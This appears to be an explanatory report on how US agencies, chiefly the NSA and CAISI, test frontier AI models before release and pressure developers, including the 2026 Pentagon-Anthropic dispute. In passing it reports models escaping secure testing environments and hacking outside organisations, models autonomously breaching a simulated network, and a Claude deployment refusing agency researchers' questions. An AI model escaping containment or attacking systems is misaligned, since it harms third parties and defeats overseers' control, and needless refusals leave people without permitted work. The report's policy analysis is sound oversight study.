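# How intelligence agencies supervise AI developers and the security of frontier model code

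## What is being protected, and which agencies are involved

In 2026 the United States gave its intelligence agencies a formal role in supervising the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. President Donald Trump signed two documents in the first week of June. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are unusually good at hacking. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer networks. Three days later, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the NSA and several departments to help "willing" companies guard their technology against foreign theft.

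Both arrangements depend on the companies' consent and concern a handful of firms. By May 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the government test models before release, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Most of what these firms own consists of files that staff copy and change every working day, which makes it harder to guard than a factory.

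### What a developer holds

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or logs. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Training code is the software that turns data and computing power into weights. Research methods are the know-how behind it, such as which data to mix in what order and which promising ideas failed. Some of this know-how is written down, but some is only in researchers' heads, so a researcher who leaves can take it without copying a file.

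Safety-critical code is the software and settings used to train, test, filter, monitor or contain a model, where a wrong change could remove a safeguard. It overlaps with training code, because the code that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests is both. Developers also hold information that would interest spies even though it wouldn't give them a model, such as release dates, planned data centres, and which banks or ministries use the product and for what.

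A foreign state would want the weights, code and methods because they would save it from having to do the work itself. The US government also worries that someone might tamper with a model that hospitals or its own soldiers rely on. Official definitions have covered theft better than tampering. The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, uses the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would substantially lower an outsider's cost of recreating, obtaining or using a model's capabilities. Weights qualify, and in some cases so do training data and code. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents probably does not, because a thief who has the weights has no use for it. But an engineer who quietly weakens that filter does damage without taking anything. A year later, Congress addressed both dangers in the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601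 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, which requires the NSA's Director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states.

### One imagined release

Suppose a company is six months from releasing a new model. Its researchers settle on a training recipe, which is spread across shared documents, chat threads and the memories of a few dozen people. Engineers turn the recipe into training code and keep it in a repository that much of the technical staff can read. The code then runs for weeks on thousands of chips, possibly in a cloud company's building, where that company's technicians can reach the machines. It saves the model's weights at intervals, so the company soon has dozens of partly trained copies to protect as well as the final one.

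Another team trains the model to refuse certain requests, writes the filters between it and the public, and sets up the monitoring meant to catch misuse. This team's work includes most of the safety-critical code. A bad change to a filter may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it, whereas a bad change to the training code tends to show up as a worse model.

Testers, some of them from the government, also have access to the model before launch. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give evaluators versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that they can measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. Some of the people using the most dangerous version of the product before launch therefore do not work for the company. How much a spy among them could take depends on whether they have a copy of the weights,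 and so the model itself, or can only send questions to the company's servers and see the answers.

On release day the company copies the weights to servers in several data centres. Its sales staff know which customers had early access, even if they have never seen the code. Customers see only the model's outputs, but a rival can collect these in bulk and use them to train a cheaper imitation, a technique called distillation. NSPM-11 lists malicious distillation among the attacks that agencies should help companies resist.

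### The agencies and their legal powers

Five bodies recur in this story.

| Agency | Its part | What it may do to a private company |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, with its AI Security Center | Foreign signals intelligence; protection of national security systems; classified tests of AI models | Test, warn and advise by agreement. It has no power to license or block a model. |
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Coordinates the intelligence agencies and sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI | Very little directly. The DNI works through other agencies. |
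| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates spying, trade-secret theft and hacking inside the United States | Search with a court's warrant, obtain records by subpoena through prosecutors, arrest suspects. |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defends civilian federal networks; helps operators of power, water, hospitals and banks | Mostly advise. Its binding directives apply to federal agencies. It has a narrow power to subpoena internet providers for the identity of a vulnerable device's owner. |
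| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Tests commercial models; serves as the industry's main contact | Whatever a company accepts in a voluntary agreement. It cannot fine or forbid. |

Only the FBI can routinely act against a developer's will, and it needs grounds such as suspected crime or foreign spying. The other entries in the table are offers of help and requests for access. Stronger tools, such as export controls and government contract terms, belong mainly to other departments.

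The AI Security Center is the NSA's point of contact with the companies. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it on 28 September 2023, and AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023) places it inside an existing NSA unit that already worked with private industry. It was first meant to serve government users and military suppliers. The US Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* gives its aim as secure adoption of AI across the national security agencies and the defence industrial base. Legislative text from the US Congress describes similar functions, mainly writing guidance and promoting secure practice, and would let the NSA's Director close the Center after three years. None of these functions includes inspecting commercial AI developers. NSPM-11 brings such developers closer to the position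 of military suppliers by offering them technical support like that given to defence contractors.

CAISI is the civilian member of the group. The Commerce Department founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The change imposes no duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). The centre's current title follows that order and appears on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, assigns it unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and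 biological and chemical weapons.

It is less clear where in government the centre's leadership will sit. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information on 12 October 2026, says the administration plans to move three senior officials out of the Commerce Department. That same month Trump gave the DNI, Jay Clayton, the job of coordinating federal work on AI. The job did not come with investigative powers, and some senators want to rule them out by law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May, has a section that, according to its heading, would deny the DNI police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers.

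Information is "classified" when officials have formally determined that its release would harm national security. They mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much harm they expect. A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see material up to a given level. The holder must also need the particular information for work. A developer's weights, even if dangerous, are ordinarily a trade secret and not classified, because the classification system covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. Most of a developer's staff can therefore work on a frontier model without a clearance but may be unable to read a classified report on what the NSA found in it.

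### Testing, protecting and buying

The agencies test developers' models, protect developers from spies, and buy their products. Press reports often confuse these three roles. In testing, an agency finds out what a model can do, especially what harm it could help someone do. In protecting a company, an agency treats it as a likely victim of spying. The agency passes on what it knows about foreign hackers, stages mock attacks on the company's systems by agreement, or helps to check employees' backgrounds. As a customer, an agency wants a reliable product soon and on good terms.

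Testing a model, protecting its developer and buying the model each require different access to the company. A tester may need only a connection to a model without safeguards. An agency that protects a developer needs network plans, access logs and perhaps information about personnel, and it may never use the model. A buyer wants a working copy, possibly inside a classified network.

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that his agency wanted access to all the models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, access could mean using a company's hosted service, installing a model in a government-controlled environment, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. The article also presents the talks as a way to speed up the NSA's purchases and links the talks to the voluntary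 testing order. Kosiba named no companies and did not confirm that any had yet given the NSA an unreleased model.

The Biden administration had separated two of these activities in NSM-25. The civilian institute tested models for danger, and each agency considering a model judged whether it suited the agency's purpose. The separation matters because an agency that badly wants a model for its own work has a reason to play down the model's faults, and a company that hopes for a contract has a reason to grant whatever access the agency requests.

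Two former officials disagree in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* about how far the line has since moved. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, contrasts Biden's reliance on a civilian standards body with Trump's approach, which brings testing in-house and writes assurance into contracts. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. The texts support Horowitz on this point more than Nguyen's contrast suggests. Biden had already told the NSA to build classified tests of models' hacking ability, and CAISI was still signing voluntary agreements under Trump. The in-house testing in NSPM-11 is mostly the testing a buyer does, which the agencies had always done themselves.

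### From a reporting duty to an invitation

The federal government did once require developers to report on their security. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, in the Federal Register (2023), rested on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that gives presidents power over industry for the sake of national defence. Companies that were building the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department, on a continuing basis, about three matters:

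- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from tampering;
- who owned and held the weights, and what physical and digital security surrounded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Until officials could write more detailed criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to reach the general model threshold in under twelve days.

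NSM-25 followed on 24 October 2024 and addressed espionage. The White House judged that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI advances, and listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and hacking as their traditional means. It gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear risks. Officials who screen foreign investments were to consider whether a deal would give outsiders access to model weights or training methods.

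Trump repealed the 2023 order and its reporting duty on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NSM-25 stayed in force for another sixteen months, although Biden had issued it to carry out that order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the wider change as an apparent shift from AI safety (models that respect human values) to AI security (protection from outside attack). By March 2026 NIST (2026) was listing the protection of American AI from adversaries among CAISI's areas of focus, so the civilian testers' work partly overlapped with the NSA's.

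Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 sped up this process. Anthropic called the model "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity and declined to release it to the public. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that the three companies agreed on 5 May to pre-release testing by CAISI, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements allowed work in classified settings, with evaluators from several agencies. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that it still lacked the staff and computing power of the companies it was testing.

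Meanwhile, an early White House draft of the executive order would have asked companies for up to 90 days to review powerful new models, according to *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, a news digest from the National Association of Manufacturers. Trump postponed the signing in May. The order he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days and rules out any mandatory licence. Neither that order nor NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25 on 5 June, restored the duty to report how a company protects its weights. The June order did change the lead agencies, with the Treasury, the NSA and CISA now designing the framework for testing before release and the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, in a consulting role.

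## How the NSA examines a model before release

The examination is based on Section 3 of Executive Order 14409. As printed in the Federal Register, this short section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a secret test of models' hacking ability and design a scheme through which developers could show the government their strongest models early. The agencies put the details into a framework that the White House has kept private. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who talked to reporters, so the text of the order is the most reliable evidence of how the process is meant to work.

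### What section 3 sets out

Section 3 begins with a benchmark, a set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare models. It measures "advanced cyber capabilities". Both the benchmark and the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" are classified. The order contains no sample tasks, but public tests of this kind ask a model to find unknown flaws in software or to break into a simulated company network. Secrecy is useful because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to pass or fail them, and because any tasks based on real military networks would help an enemy. But it also prevents the developer from checking how the NSA scored its model.

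The NSA's Director decides whether a model is above the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order gives none of the three a veto. The developer may never learn the result, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office interprets this to mean that the NSA Director judges when sharing is appropriate.

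Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objecting that a developer can refuse to take part but "can't decline the label". He is right about the text, but under the order the label carries no penalty and does not stop a company from selling the model. It would hurt a developer mainly if customers or other parts of the government treated it as a warning.

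The next steps are voluntary. While a model is still in development, its developer may ask whether it will count as covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public does. Breaking Defense misreads this period as the 30 days before publication. The order sets no minimum for the government's access and doesn't specify how long the partners' access lasts.

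To get access, government officials must accept "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk. The insider-risk requirement addresses the possibility that the government's own testers might steal or leak secrets. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results, and warns that storing these details in federal systems would attract attackers. A tester with a copy of the weights could do more damage. The order leaves the definition of "appropriate" to the framework and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company whose secrets leaked from the NSA would have to sue under a contract or some other law.

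The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank that has the model for a few weeks can use it to look for flaws in its own systems and fix them before criminals get the same tool. Many partners will find the same flaws in widely used software, so section 2 of the order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search, confirm the flaws and decide which patches go out first. The clearinghouse was due on 2 July and opened in mid-July.

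Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this the most important clause because it ruled out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It also points out that a mandatory system would need the benchmark first. The clause is narrower than press summaries suggest, because it limits only what section 3 authorises and leaves the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls, unchanged. Whether the whole arrangement works as a licence in practice is disputed.

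### From Mythos to a 30-day window

The order resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos two months earlier, except that the government now gets access first. According to Breaking Defense, such models can discover thousands of unknown vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them, so Anthropic first shared a preview with about 150 organisations that work on cyber defence. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House began to reconsider its hands-off policy when Mythos was announced.

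Officials had no clear legal authority to make developers submit to vetting, as Lawfare noted while the White House was still considering a review system. Existing powers did allow a voluntary trial period. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), citing the Washington Post, described a dispute in May between the spy agencies and the Commerce Department over who should do the testing. The order settled the dispute largely in the NSA's favour, at least for testing related to hacking.

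Trump called off the May signing hours beforehand, telling reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who reportedly led opposition to the earlier draft, called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

Sacks may be right if a developer runs the government's tests alongside its own final checks. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that OpenAI had delayed its latest tools in the summer of 2026 while the administration completed the framework. That delay came from unfinished rules, so it does not show that a 30-day window would slow developers down. But Sacks's post addressed only the companies' schedules, not how long a useful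 test takes.

### The August framework

The agencies met their deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. On 4 August officials went through the framework with company staff at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *Baffling*, reported that only companies in the process would receive it. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to read the framework. A White House official conceded to Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that it was unclassified, but said this did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House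 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments.

Reporters obtained two versions of the definition of a covered frontier model. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it is a closed-source model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Ramkumar's sources described a narrower definition, in which the state-of-the-art capabilities must be in cybersecurity and hacking. According to both reports, nobody has clearly defined "state-of-the-art", and Ramkumar's sources expected developers and officials to disagree about it.

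The wording matters because a fixed standard and a relative one can cover different models. A fixed threshold covers any model that can hack as well as Mythos did in April, no matter who builds it or when. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the current best, a company that reaches the Mythos level a year late may be exempt, even though its model can do as much harm to a hospital that never patched its systems. The order's text suggests a fixed threshold, but the leaks suggest a moving one. The NSA may have combined the two, for example by raising the threshold whenever the best models improve.

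The scheme exempts open-weight models. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, a Reuters report, gives Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, from Bloomberg, reports that the exemption also covers Chinese open-weight models. It quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who praised open-source AI and said that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted.

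The exemption leaves out open-weight models, which in one respect most need testing before release. The developer of a closed model can add a filter after launch or cut off a customer who abuses it, but nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. The best defence of the exemption is that open models usually trail closed ones, so by the time an open model reaches a dangerous level, defenders have had months with a closed model of similar strength. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers have typically lagged in this way, but that a recent wave of Chinese open models rivals the top American products. One of them is Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot released in July. Moonshot would probably not have joined the testing even if Washington had invited it. The NSA can still download an open-weight model and test it after release, but the trusted partners lose their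 head start.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a permanent testing law. They warned against placing opaque restrictions on American systems while Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more predictable.

### Who takes part, and what the NSA wants

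The White House has not published a list of participants. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. A company can agree to the procedure without submitting a model under it. Nvidia's Nemotron models, for instance, are open-weight and therefore exempt. Ramkumar's sources thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would in effect have to work with the administration, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not.

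By late August there was still no public sign that the scheme had begun. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, had said the agency wanted all the models, but DiMolfetta noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational or that any company had supplied a model through it. Kosiba's goal also goes well beyond section 3, which offers access only to models above a threshold, for a month at most, and the August framework excludes open-weight models. To get every model and keep using it, the NSA would have to buy or download most of them. NSPM-11 encourages this by directing agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and to use several suppliers.

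The NSA was already using the kind of model it now has to judge. DiMolfetta cites New York Times reporting that the agency was experimenting with versions of Mythos. Officials said the agency was using the model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This experience should make the NSA a better examiner, because its hackers know what a useful attack looks like. It also means the NSA will sometimes find a model dangerous for the same reasons it finds the model useful.

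The choice of trusted partners is the only part of the process with a visible track record, which began before the framework existed. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* describes the partners as vetted by the federal government and reports that the Commerce Department also cleared Anthropic on 26 June to give its Mythos 5 model to a small set of approved organisations. GPT-5.6 got the go-ahead for broad release on 8 July, twelve days after the preview, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical think-tank account that cites Axios for the date.

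In mid-July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cited two people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously picked the members of their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves releases. If CNBC's sources are right, the government had more control over who got access in July than the order gives it, because the order has the company and the government choose partners together. It is not public whether the August framework restored the company's share in the choice.

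### One imagined model, January to March 2027

In this example, the company from the imagined release described earlier wants to start selling its new model on 31 March 2027. It builds closed models and has decided to cooperate fully. All the dates below are invented, and the right-hand column shows what section 3 provides at each point.

| Date | What happens | What section 3 provides |
|---|---|---|
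| 4 January | Training ends. Staff start using the model for their own programming and research. | No duty to report this. |
| 11 January | The company asks the government whether the model is covered. | The company may ask during development. |
| 25 January | The NSA's Director finds the model above the threshold. | The Director decides. There is no deadline for an answer. |
| 1 February | Government testers get a version without safeguards. | Access for up to 30 days, with protection against leaks and insiders. |
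| 3 March | Twenty partners get the model, among them two banks, a power company and several software makers. | Company and government choose the partners together. The number and the length of this stage are open. |
| 31 March | The public gets the model. | No licence required. |

The "30-day" process takes 58 days here, from the day the government first gets access to the day the model is publicly released. The company could shorten it by giving the partners one week instead of four, but the partners would have less time to fix what they find.

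To score the model on 25 January, the NSA must be able to run it, but the 30 days of access apply to models the NSA has already designated. The company might let the testers in earlier than the order asks, or it might run the benchmark itself, which would mean showing classified tasks to employees with clearances. Otherwise, the scoring has to take place within the 30 days and uses up some of them. Semafor reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, which would favour early access by agreement.

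Suppose the testers find on 20 February that the model can take over the control system of a water plant. They can tell the company, propose a filter and ask for more time, but Section 3 gives them no power to extend the window past 3 March or stop the release. A cautious company would probably wait, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. It might also retrain the model to refuse such requests. The released version would then differ from the one the NSA examined, and the order has no provision for a second examination.

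### Where the process can fail

The imagined company volunteered at every step. The Congressional Research Service lists three gaps in the scheme: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, and the review is too short. If a developer declined, the NSA could still examine its model after release by opening an account like any other customer. But it would be testing the model with its safeguards on, and by then criminals could open accounts too.

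The largest firms seem unlikely to skip the review, since executives told the Wall Street Journal that doing so would be risky if safety concerns came up later. Smaller developers are in a worse position. Semafor predicted that companies outside the August briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the terms, and Nolan found smaller laboratories unhappy with the arrangement. A smaller developer might also build a dangerous model without realising that the government would consider it covered.

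A second weakness is that the benchmark measures only hacking. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. CAISI tests for such dangers under its own agreements, but a low score at the NSA would not trigger the 30 days of access or the choice of trusted partners. Axios' version of the definition, which refers more broadly to "national security risks", might allow the agencies to cover such a model, but Ramkumar's version would not.

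Some computer security dangers don't look like a break-in, and a benchmark made of simulated networks could easily miss them. One example is a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on the subject. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the affected systems. This is the most recent public sign that the NSA and the developers work together on what new models can do. It is weak evidence for the section 3 process, because the statement attributes the discoveries to the companies' disclosures, not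 to a government test.

The timetable also doesn't cover what happens inside the company. In the imagined case, employees used the model for four weeks before a government tester did, and the company could have kept it in-house for a year without triggering any deadline. In that time, a spy could steal the weights or the model itself could do harm, as other models did in 2026. In the weeks before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped secure testing environments and hacked outside organisations. An examination tied to the release date comes too late to prevent such accidents. The government has responded outside section 3. In October the NSA, CISA and NIST issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises. According to CNA's *US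 administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, six companies that signed an accord with the administration have also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to announce by then how they will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

Thirty days may be enough to run an existing test, but building a new one takes longer, and models now outgrow tests quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that also examines models before launch, spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, an AFP report published in The Straits Times in December, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours, without human help, the first time the institute used the test. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra,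 also solved it. The network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result does not show that they could do the same to a well-guarded company. But the institute considers its findings a minimum estimate of what the two models can do, partly because they carried out original security research, which it had not seen a model do before.

Once a model solves a test on the first attempt, examiners can no longer use that test to measure how much more the model can do. The NSA may have harder tasks in reserve, but outsiders cannot tell because its benchmark is secret. If it has none, it would run into this problem with the imagined company's model in the first half of February. A replacement that took as long to build as Zero Energy would be ready in July, more than three months after the public release.

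## Why a voluntary arrangement is hard to refuse

A developer can decline the NSA's review and sell its model anyway, because the executive order sets no penalty for refusing. But the government also buys the developer's products, controls its exports and can tell military suppliers to stop using its models. In the first half of 2026, officials used these powers twice against Anthropic, once over contract terms and once over two models it had just released. Neither dispute is known to have begun with a refusal to be tested, but other developers could see how the government might use the same powers against them.

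### The powers outside the order

| Means of pressure | Legal basis | Used against an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or dropping a supplier | Ordinary procurement law | Yes. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has demanded "any lawful use" terms. |
| Duty to end contracts | NSPM-11, section 3(b) | No known case |
| Rule that no vendor may disable a military system | NSPM-11, section 2(c), through contract clauses | No known case |
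| Supply-chain-risk designation for national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Yes, against Anthropic in March 2026. A court struck it down in August. |
| Supply-chain-risk designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Yes, against Anthropic in March 2026. An appeals court upheld it in September. |
| Export controls | Commerce Department licensing rules | Yes, against Anthropic for 18 days in June 2026 |
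| Compulsory orders or reports | Defense Production Act | Biden used it for his reporting duty. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026. |

Government agencies can choose to drop a supplier, but NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), requires them to do so in some cases. Under section 3(b), the Pentagon, the DNI and other agencies with national security systems must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This requirement extends to subcontractors. An agency can end a contract for convenience, which requires no fault by the supplier, or for default, which treats the supplier as having broken its obligations and can leave it paying for a replacement. An agency that still needs the company can grant a waiver for up to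 a year, for purposes such as testing or sharing intelligence about threats, but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Declining the NSA's review would probably not count as such conduct by itself. The policies in section 2 are mostly instructions to agencies, including one to get the most advanced models to national security staff without delay. An agency head could argue that a company frustrates that policy if it keeps withholding models. The argument would be weak, but the memorandum creates no right to contest it in court, so the company would have to rely on its contract or on procurement law.

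Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that, after a sale, no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Developers can normally suspend a customer's account or quickly replace a model they host. To sell to the military, a developer has to supply a version it cannot switch off. The rule prevents a company from extracting concessions by threatening to cut off the forces, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault after delivery could only warn the Pentagon and ask it to stop using the model.

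Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets section 3(b) as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, but the wording is narrower. A contractual limit gives a company grounds for complaint, but not the "capability" to disable anything. This matters because a contractual limit was all that Anthropic had.

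### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of this dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. A Pentagon agency vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

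That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve without restrictions. The California district court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because they treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

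Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies cut the company off within days.

The formal designations followed on 3 March, under both laws in the table. Pentagon regulations for the first law call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The government's whole written case was a four-page memo from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic might alter or disable its models during a war. On 4 March he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said he thought they were "very close".

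Anthropic filed a separate case against each designation on 9 March. The first law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for publicly criticising the Pentagon. By then the government had dropped its claim about a back door. A Claude model installed on military systems does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but she found no legal basis for ordering military contractors to stop all business with the company.

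FASCSA, the second law, has a broader definition that covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September, two of three appeals judges in Washington upheld the designation under it. The majority did not require malicious intent. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

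Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the majority relied on. Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Both incidents look weaker as evidence in Lin's account. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The supposed objection came from an unnamed executive talking to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

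Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a better argument for the Pentagon than those in Michael's memo. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he is concerned about the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a poor one for making contractors abandon Anthropic in work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's announcement did.

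The government did not act as though Anthropic were a saboteur. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before it let outsiders use the model in April, and Lin cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it that month. According to DiMolfetta's article, the agency was still experimenting with Mythos in August. The legal basis for this is not public. The Pentagon had given itself until 30 September to stop using Anthropic's products, so the NSA had not missed the deadline, but a phase-out does not readily explain why it adopted a new model. The appeals court held that the government's continuing work with Anthropic was limited and did not undermine the designation. Lin found that the government had offered no evidence to explain that work.

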